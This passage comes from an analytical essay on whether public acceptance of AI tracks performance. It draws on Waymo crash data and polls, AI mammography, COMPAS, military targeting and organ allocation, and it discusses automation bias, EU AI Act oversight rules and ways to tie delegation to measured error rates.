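That finding would complicate any study of familiarity and advice. People who often consult chatbots may be more willing to take advice from anyone, so they could follow an AI's advice more than others do even if familiarity had no effect. A researcher could check by recording participants' past use of AI and then randomly assigning them to receive advice from an AI or a human. If regular users followed the AI's advice more than other participants did, but followed the human's advice no more than the others did, general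 openness to advice couldn't explain the difference.

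## Does public acceptance follow how well AI systems perform?

Researchers can tell people in an experiment exactly how often a system succeeds, but outside experiments people have to find out for themselves, usually from the news or from using the system. Driverless cars are the best test of whether acceptance follows performance, because they have a public crash record and pollsters have asked Americans about them since at least 2017. Driving counts as a moral decision here because it distributes serious harm among passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, even though driving well is mostly a matter of skill.

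### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all cities | 0.67 | 3.77 |
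| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Any injury, Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Serious injury or death, all cities | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo calculated these figures itself, and the size of its lead depends on how it estimates human crashes. It raises the human rate because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which may partly explain why the human rate is over three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar. If San Francisco's drivers crashed only as often as Phoenix's, Waymo's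 lead there would shrink from 90% to about 66%.

An outside analysis also favours Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco, they had only 35% fewer reportable crashes, and in Austin their rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample there was small. Other companies don't publish how far their cars drive, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates, which may be better or worse than Waymo's.

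### Failures that the crash rate misses

Waymo's comparison leaves out human driving on freeways, where California's regulators have intervened. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year. The company told Sataua that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

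Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Similar incidents led to the first pause in May, and in June the company recalled its cars over the same risk (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). After the November ban, it issued two more recalls, which *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) linked to closed lanes and to people directing traffic by hand. The two recalls affected all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

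Self-driving cars also failed on ordinary streets. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve the cars by hand at least 63 times. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a federal inquiry into whether Waymo's software update kept its cars from passing stopped school buses. Regulators opened the inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update.

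A taxi that drives into roadworks and hits nobody doesn't raise the crash rate, but it could have killed a worker. These failures can also affect many cars at once, because the whole fleet runs on similar software. Human drivers crash more, but 1,500 of them wouldn't all fail to cross dark junctions on the same evening. The crash record is still strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they have driven most, but it is much weaker evidence about their safety on freeways, in rare emergencies or with next year's software.

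### National opinion

If acceptance followed reliability, Americans should have become more willing to ride in driverless cars as Waymo's cars drove more miles safely. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* compares Gallup polls from 2018 and October 2025. Kelley Blue Book, a car-buying guide, reports surveys by the motoring association AAA. In *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), the market-research firm JD Power combines several questions about comfort and buying intentions into an index from 0 to 100.

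| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Roads would be safest with only driverless cars (James) | 18% (2018) | 13% (2025) |
| Roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers (James) | 47% (2018) | 58% (2025) |
| Would own or lease a driverless car (James) | 19% (2018) | 19% (2025) |
| Would trust a self-driving car (Kelley Blue Book) | 15% (2022) | 13% (2025) |
| Confidence index (JD Power) | 37 (2023) | 39 (2026) |

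None of these measures shows a clear rise. In surveys from 2019 to 2025, drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways, according to the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026).

Acceptance also did not rise with familiarity, in the sense of knowing about the technology. The share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% in 2024 to 58% in 2026, while JD Power's index stayed at 39. In the Gallup polls, the share who expected driverless cars to be common within five years rose from 19% to 31%, but the share who wanted one did not rise.

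People can only respond to a safety record they know about, and most Americans either don't know Waymo's or don't believe it. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 US citizens in May, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% thought a driverless car was. More people expected widespread use of driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries (34%) than to reduce them (21%). People who refuse a robotaxi because they think a human drives more safely are still judging on merit.

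But many supporters of driverless taxis must have had reasons other than perceived safety. In the same survey, 31% supported allowing driverless taxis in their own town, over four times as many as thought a driverless car was the safer ride. When asked about the advantages of driverless taxis, people most often chose not having to tip (45%) and being able to get one at any hour (40%), while only 17% chose fewer accidents.

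There are small signs that public beliefs are moving closer to how well AI actually drives. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI drives worse than people fell by seven percentage points between 2023 and 2026, although the share who think it drives better hardly changed.

Publicised accidents are more clearly linked to opinion. Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, describes AAA surveys from before and after several well-known crashes, two of them fatal. The share of American drivers who would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73%. That ten-point rise within months is larger than any change that years of safe driving have produced in the national polls. The surveys can't prove that the crashes caused the rise, but the crashes are the most obvious explanation.

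Waymo's failures in 2026 may have hurt its reputation without putting off customers. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that people's impression of the company worsened that year while more of them considered using it. The November suspension is too recent for any of these national polls to show its effect.

### Riders and residents

People who have ridden in a driverless car are far more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else, according to Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time. They also counted people who were only somewhat comfortable, and found that 72% of riders and 21%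 of non-riders were comfortable riding alone.

Much of this gap must come from who chooses to ride, since people who are afraid of driverless cars seldom order one. Riders also tend to be younger, richer and more educated. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree.

Comparing only people who have not ridden avoids part of this problem. A 2024 JD Power survey found that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 20% of people without experience in the general population. ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis* reports that the figure for riders was 76%. Seeing the cars around town might therefore raise confidence by up to 14 points. The effect is probably smaller, because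 companies launch robotaxis in places like San Francisco and Phoenix, where people may have been keener to begin with.

San Francisco provides the best evidence of a change over time. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), by the local advocacy group GrowSF, reports that the share of voters who supported driverless taxis in the city rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025. Strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%. Both sets of figures come from the same city, so differences between cities can't explain the rise.

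GrowSF credits both familiarity and the cars' performance. Supporters of driverless taxis cited performance more often. 30% said the cars were safer than human driving, 16% that they were safer than ride-sharing services, and 18% that they were dependable or efficient, while only 12% called them the way of the future. But people may not know what changed their minds, and a resident who often sees robotaxis stop at crossings gets used to them while also learning how they drive. Still, the timing suggests that having the cars around was not enough, since Waymo had expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and 51% of voters still opposed driverless taxis in 2023.

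The blackout doesn't seem to have turned the city against self-driving cars. In a later *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters, republished by Mass Transit, 42% thought the cars were a good thing, 18% had a negative view and 39% had mixed feelings. The question was different, so the 42% isn't a fall from 67%.

Waymo has operated in Los Angeles since 2023, but residents have not shown the same enthusiasm. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* surveyed 1,280 county residents in early 2026 and found that only 9% considered driverless cars safe from accidents and injuries, the lowest figure for any form of transport. The figure was similar for taxis with drivers, such as Uber (12%), but higher for private cars (27%). Yet Waymo reports 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles. Only 5% of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, and the county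 is so large that many people may rarely see one.

Smaller studies elsewhere fit either explanation. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) found high trust in robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where they already operate, but it had only 211 online responses. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports a November 2026 poll in Toronto, where Waymo has no public service. Respondents were willing to let Waymo test cars only with a human behind the wheel. Residents with no experience of the service had little except the news to judge it by, and that month's news included the freeway ban.

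Driverless cars also raise moral questions that crash rates can't settle. In the YouGov survey, 59% named job losses among drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share as named technical malfunctions. In San Francisco, progressives opposed the cars by 30% to 25%, while moderates favoured them by 54% to 10%. A former city transport chief told the *Chronicle* that progressives worry more about technology displacing labour. Someone can accept every figure in Waymo's table and still vote against it because of job losses. Riding in the cars doesn't remove the wish for control either, since Batur and Pendyala found that riders were just as likely as non-riders to want community oversight and a way to take over manually.

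### Reading scans and allocating organs

In medicine, researchers can measure a system's performance by assigning patients to it at random. Gommers and colleagues (2026) did this in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read every breast scan, as is ordinarily done. In the other group, software first sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest.

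Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although this difference could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. Radiologists still made the diagnosis, but the clinics let the software decide which women's scans got a second reader.

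Breast screening involves a moral choice about how many healthy women to frighten with false alarms for each extra cancer found. The Swedish result is unusually easy to accept because AI found more cancers without more false alarms. If it had also caused more false alarms, doctors and patients could have agreed on the figures but still disagreed about whether to use the AI.

Patients seem to want AI to help with scans and a human to stay in charge. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 65% of US adults said they would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, but 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on it to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ongena et al., 2021) found that most of 922 Dutch women opposed having AI read mammograms without a radiologist. Both surveys came years before the Swedish results,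 so they can't show whether good results change people's minds. The share of Americans who think AI gives worse medical advice than people has recently fallen, according to Gallup, but chatbot advice is different from software that reads scans.

Organ allocation leaves much more of the moral choice to the system. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, surveyed 172 people in the United Kingdom, and 69.2% found the use of AI acceptable. Most (72.7%) said it would not make them less likely to donate their own organs. Respondents expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than humans, but worried that it would miss important details of a case. This response is more favorable than the aversion Bigman and Gray found for surgery and parole, and it is consistent with the kidney experiments, where people started near the middle of the scale.

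Respondents were judging a proposal, so the 69.2% can't reflect a track record. Even for a system in use, survival figures couldn't show whether past drinking should lower someone's place on the list. Someone may trust the software to predict survival but disagree with how much weight it gives to survival. Respondents were also split on whether the AI should learn from earlier human decisions or follow objectives that people had chosen for it.

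### A court tool that survived its error record

COMPAS, the software that predicts whether defendants will be re-arrested, has one of the best-known error records of any AI system. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica checked its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, against what happened over the next two years:

| Error | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
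| Not re-arrested, but rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Re-arrested, but rated lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest whatever a defendant's race. Both sides could be right, because when two groups have different re-arrest rates, an imperfect tool generally can't give scores the same meaning in both groups and also make each kind of error equally often in both. Better engineering can reduce this conflict, but somebody still has to choose between the two kinds of fairness.

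On reliability alone, COMPAS was unimpressive but not clearly worse than people. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave short descriptions of defendants to online participants with no legal training. A group's majority prediction about reoffending was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Judges might do better or worse than these participants, so a court can't tell from this comparison how much it would gain or lose by dropping the software.

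Courts kept using COMPAS after ProPublica's report. Less than two months later, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided they also saw warnings about the tool's limits and didn't let the score determine the sentence. The ruling is weak evidence of public acceptance, because defendants and voters had no part in it. Few Americans would let AI decide on parole unsupervised, but it is impossible to tell whether COMPAS's error record contributed to this without polls that asked the same question before and after 2016.

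### Targets in Iran

The public knows far less about how well military AI performs. The American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

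AI's role in the Minab strike is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

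These accounts don't include an error rate for Maven or for the officers who would otherwise have picked the targets, so we can't tell from them whether the system made mistakes more or less likely. If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, the strike was based on a factual error about what was in the building. Perfect information would not settle the moral question of how many civilian deaths a military target can justify, and that question comes up more often with a faster system.

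The public was hostile to such use long before the war. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, letting AI decide whether to launch missiles was among the least acceptable uses. In the survey by Horowitz and colleagues, even people who used AI in everyday life were not significantly more supportive of autonomous weapons. Both surveys were about machines that decide or select targets themselves, whereas the one Amodei describes leaves the decision to a human. Both were also done before the deaths at Minab, so they can't show whether those deaths changed anyone's mind.

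### What it costs to delegate by familiarity

Harm can result when people rely too much on an AI system that performs badly or too little on one that performs well. Suppose a health service makes 10,000 decisions in each of two fields, and human staff get 8% of them wrong in both. In one field the service can use a familiar AI system that gets 12% wrong, and in the other an unfamiliar one that gets 4% wrong. Staff trust the familiar system, so they give it 70% of the decisions in its field but give the unfamiliar one only 20%.

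In the familiar system's field, the AI makes 840 errors (12% of 7,000) and the staff make 240 (8% of 3,000). In the other field, the AI makes 80 (4% of 2,000) and the staff make 640 (8% of 8,000). The total is 1,800. Other ways of dividing the work give these results:

| Share delegated to the familiar system | Share delegated to the unfamiliar system | Errors in the familiar system's field | Errors in the unfamiliar system's field | Total |
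|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 1,080 | 720 | 1,800 |
| None | None | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| All | All | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 20% | 70% | 880 | 520 | 1,400 |
| None | All | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

Delegating by familiarity is worse than not using AI at all. Swapping the two shares would prevent 400 errors without any change to the technology. Fully calibrated delegation, where the service uses only the system that outperforms its staff, would prevent 600.

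Of those 600 avoidable errors, 280 come from using the worse system for 7,000 decisions, because it makes four more errors per hundred than the staff. The other 320 come from refusing the better system for 8,000 decisions, because the staff make four more errors per hundred than it would. In this example, too much caution about the unfamiliar system causes slightly more errors than too much trust in the familiar one.

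The result depends on which system is familiar. If the familiar system were the one with the 4% error rate, the same habits would lead to 1,400 errors, fewer than with no AI. The example also treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that people agree on what an error is. They mostly agree about a missed tumour, but not about a place on a transplant list.

Refusing a better system can lead to deaths in real cases too. If Waymo's comparison is right, people driving themselves on streets in its cities have about 310 more crashes with injuries per 100 million miles than Waymo's cars would, including about 20 in which someone is seriously hurt or killed. If other screening programmes got the Swedish results, then for every 1,000 women with breast cancer, the old procedure would miss about 67 cancers that screening with AI would have caught. Some of the women whose cancers were missed would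 die because of the delay, though the trial didn't measure how many. Their deaths would be very hard to publicise, because nobody could tell which women the software would have saved.

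## What does this imply for oversight?

If a kidney exchange had used matching software for five years and most of its patients approved, the managers would probably cite that approval to anyone who proposed stricter checks. The argument against letting them do so has four steps:

1. People become more willing to accept an AI system once it is in use, whether it decides well or badly.
2. Their acceptance therefore can't show that the system is fit for the job.
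3. Whoever deploys a system first controls how people become familiar with it.
4. First deployers can therefore produce the consent that they later cite as a reason to leave the system alone.

The first step, that deployment always wins people over, is too strong. Acceptance fell in Switzerland as AI spread, and people who watched a forecasting model make errors chose it less often. But the second step needs only a weaker premise, that the public responds to good and bad systems in much the same way. Suppose half of all deployed systems are good, and after some years the public accepts 70% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Learning that the public accepts a system then raises the chance that it is good from 50% to only 54%. If a scandal halved both acceptance rates, the figure would still be 54%. So the cases where exposure lowered acceptance don't make acceptance a better guide to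 quality.

Acceptance is better evidence that an AI system works well when people can see its results. San Francisco residents see driverless taxis every day, so they may well be able to tell a safe fleet from a dangerous one, but hardly anyone can judge parole software this way.

The third step is partly right. In the college admissions experiment by Tariq and colleagues, algorithms gained much more support from being the usual method when they had not failed a test than when they had. Early deployers therefore benefit most before anyone exposes a failure, and they often hold the records needed to expose one. But deploying early doesn't guarantee support, since about half of San Francisco's voters still opposed driverless taxis the year after Waymo expanded there.

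Early deployers also have a legal advantage in Europe. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets rules for "high-risk" systems that will start to apply in December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, exempts systems already in service by then from those rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring program in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might never have to comply.

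The fourth step depends on how public acceptance affects regulators. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer compared AI with aviation, genetically modified organisms, disinformation and retail self-checkouts, and found that public distrust tends to accompany politicisation, which commonly leads to regulation. Five cases can't establish much, but if the pattern holds, people who have got used to a system put less pressure on anyone to inspect it. Bad systems may also provoke too little anger. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites research in which people were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a human was.

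### What public consent can settle

Consent also matters for legitimacy, whether or not people consent more readily to reliable systems. As Laux and colleagues describe, some scholars of risk regulation want experts to decide which risks are worth taking, because laypeople misjudge costs and benefits. Others reply that knowing less about a risk doesn't reduce a person's right to a say in it. The reply is especially strong for public services, because citizens pay for them either way and usually can't go elsewhere.

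Outcome data can't settle how a kidney exchange should rank its patients. Doctors have no special authority on that question either, so the views of patients and the public are a large part of what could justify any answer.

Ignoring those views can also do practical harm. In an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues, described in the same review, US residents were less willing to take a case to court if an algorithm would judge it, even though they recognised that the process might be quicker and cheaper. If an accurate algorithm deters people from going to court, it does harm that its error rate doesn't measure.

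Consent carries little weight if people didn't know what they were agreeing to or couldn't have refused. A survey taken five years after deployment, when the doctors' committee no longer exists, has both problems. The Norwegian deliberative poll is a better model, because its participants were well informed and the authorities were still considering the uses of AI in question. A hospital could hold a similar event before buying any software and ask participants how it should rank patients.

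Such an event still couldn't show how often the software makes mistakes. If patients reject its priorities, the hospital has a good reason not to use it. But if they reject the software because they wrongly believe it makes more mistakes than doctors, the hospital should first show them both error rates.

### Why a human in the loop is only a partial answer

Most people in the American and Swiss surveys wanted a human to supervise AI or to make the decision. A supervisor helps only by catching errors, and the main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A transplant coordinator makes the first kind by approving an incompatible match recommended by the software,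 and the second by not noticing that it has left a patient off the list.

Automation bias can lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile's automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe failed, contributing to three deaths. The military's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

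Their own experiment tested how people's background in AI affects their response to its advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had a few seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an adversary. In most rounds they then saw a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. These are the estimated chances that people switched after seeing an AI's suggestion:

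| Measure of background in AI | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (programming, or using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background deferred to the AI more than people with none, and people with a lot deferred less. Horowitz and Kahn think beginners know enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to see its limits.

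The table doesn't measure automation bias directly, because it also counts switches from a wrong answer to a right one, which are good use of advice. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, is a better indication. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The table's last column also rests on few people, since only 25 out of 9,016 got full marks on the quiz. The experiment measured familiarity with AI in general, whereas an overseer becomes familiar with one particular system.

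Other evidence suggests that people who like AI check it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions on an annotation task. They were less likely to correct errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If staff grow fonder of a system as they use it, they may correct fewer of its errors, which would weaken the human checks that reassured the public.

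Experts seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four without it tested experts on the kind of task they do at work. Many of the others used online workers, who had little reason to check carefully, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites research in which less experienced doctors were more likely to change a diagnosis when a computer disagreed. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate how often a senior transplant surgeon would approve a bad list.

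Researchers know much less about how the same overseer's behaviour changes over months of use. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that people can keep reviewing and approving an AI agent's work while paying it only superficial attention. Wang and Baiocchi modelled how people might check less and less, grow tired of alerts, or learn when to rely on the algorithm. In one of their models, each mistake makes a person rely on the algorithm less, but only if the person finds out about the mistake before the next decision, which parole boards almost never do.

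Human oversight can make the public feel safer even when the overseer catches no errors. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment by Aoki in which more people trusted a care plan prepared with AI when they read that a human was still involved. Kramer and colleagues found no such effect when they told people that a human could override the computer, so the reassurance may depend on the setting. Where oversight does reassure people, a hospital could win acceptance for its AI by appointing a coordinator who has no time to read the lists. A manager who had delegated decisions to the AI to avoid responsibility could also blame the coordinator for mistakes.

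### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

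The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in those fields could get someone detained.

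None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, credit, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

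Kidney-matching software might not fall under the Act, whose definition of AI systems excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. However, the 2026 amendment lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among the types of AI, and matching software searches for the best set of swaps.

Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). The bigger weakness is that an overseer can have this awareness and still approve hundreds of decisions a day without reading them. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective". *Regulating for Trust* (2023), which analyses 16 factors that affect trust in AI, concludes that raising awareness of such biases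 probably influences trust less than regulating which tasks AI may perform.

### Trustworthy or merely acceptable?

The AI Act is meant to promote "trustworthy" AI. Laux and colleagues, writing about the 2021 proposal, argue that it wrongly equates trustworthiness with acceptable remaining risk, which a system's own developer would usually judge before putting it on the market. They object that institutions have to keep earning trustworthiness through controls, communication and accountability, so it can't be settled at launch. They also warn that an official label blurs the difference between deserving trust and receiving it. The final Act still requires someone to judge the remaining risk "acceptable".

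Defenders of the approach reply that the law uses "trustworthiness" in its own sense. According to *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), the term in the Act refers to managing risks under the authority of law, not to personal opinion. Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, add that nobody has time to investigate every system they depend on. The Act therefore divides the work among developers, users and regulators, and sets requirements that serve as "proxies of trustworthiness", which a patient can rely on without testing the software.

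Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, take a middle position. Useful systems always carry some risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable, and that decision involves values. They criticise the proposal for requiring developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". European regulators had interpreted the same phrase strictly for medical devices, ruling out economic considerations, and some consultants then advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer open judgments about what is reasonable, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected.

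The defenders are right that a legal test of risk can be a good proxy for merit, even if it has little to do with how much people trust AI. But its reliability depends on who applies it, and a developer who wants to sell a system is a poor judge of its risk. The Act also aims to increase the use of AI, not only to limit its risks. A government with both aims could easily treat growing acceptance as a sign that the safeguards work.

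### Tying delegation to performance

Regulators could instead require a system to do at least as well as the people it would replace before anyone may use it. They would have to measure the human error rate, because people guess it badly. They would also need a lot of data when the worst errors are rare. By a common rule of thumb, if a system makes no serious errors in *n* trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death. A new driverless car would therefore have to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was safer, and no company could do that before taking its cars onto public roads.

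A threshold could protect people without changing their opinions much. Describing the AI in the aircraft experiment as having undergone "extensive testing and training" raised switching by less than two percentage points. Among people with below-average trust in AI, the description made little difference.

Publishing a system's error record beside the human one is much better supported, since a side-by-side comparison led most people in Bigman and Gray's surgery study to favor the computer. The record should also show who suffers the errors, which COMPAS's overall error rate hid. However, Laux and colleagues mention that annual reports on animal experiments in Britain seem only to have increased mistrust of scientists. Lower trust is the right result if a system's record is bad, but disclosure could also reduce support for a good system.

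Deployers could also say plainly when nobody has shown that a system works. In one of the kidney experiments, this cancelled the benefit of hearing that exchanges already used computers. Such a disclosure takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it comes from that one experiment, and it would count equally against good and bad systems that are too new to have a record.

Under the 2021 proposal for independent audits, developers could choose and would pay their own auditor, so a lenient auditor could expect more business. Regulators could remove that incentive by assigning the auditors. No one has tested whether audits make public acceptance depend more on an AI system's quality. Laypeople may reasonably see a developer's willingness to be audited as a good sign, but it would mislead them if the auditors passed everything.

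Several ways of keeping overseers alert have experimental support. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations of the AI's answer sometimes made over-reliance worse, but reduced it when they made the answer easy to check. To apply the first finding, a kidney panel might rank a few patients by hand before opening the software's list.

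Hospitals could test their overseers by planting errors in the lists and counting how many they catch, with a safeguard to keep those errors from reaching patients. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a coordinator catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the measured detection rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. With 80 caught out of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. Telling overseers which errors they missed should also help, as feedback helped the students in the quiz experiment by Jones and colleagues.

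The case for rotating overseers is weaker. Rotation makes sense if people check less the longer they use a system, but researchers haven't established that they do, and replacing experienced staff with beginners could make checking worse. A hospital could instead have its experienced doctors alternate between checking the software and choosing patients without it. That would keep their skills fresh and give the hospital a current human error rate for comparison.

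Finally, institutions can make delegation reversible. California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways at short notice because people can still drive themselves. A hospital that has dissolved its committee can't switch back so quickly. Reversal is harder still because the public supports whatever is already in place, so it helps to decide before deployment when the system will be reviewed. The AI Act provides for limited trials in "regulatory sandboxes", where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. Each member state should have at least one by August 2027.

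Limited trials also address the complaint that oversight is too cautious. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only provided more time. Delay does harm people. In the health service example, refusing the better system for all 10,000 decisions causes 400 avoidable errors, as many as adopting the worse one.

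If the service doesn't know which kind of system it has, it can give the AI 1,000 of those decisions, chosen at random, and leave the rest to its staff. If the AI is the bad kind, the trial causes about 40 extra errors instead of 400, and 1,000 decisions are enough to tell the two kinds apart with high confidence. But this works only where somebody can soon check which decisions were wrong. To run the same trial on parole software, a court would have to release some prisoners the software had rated dangerous, and few judges would agree to that.
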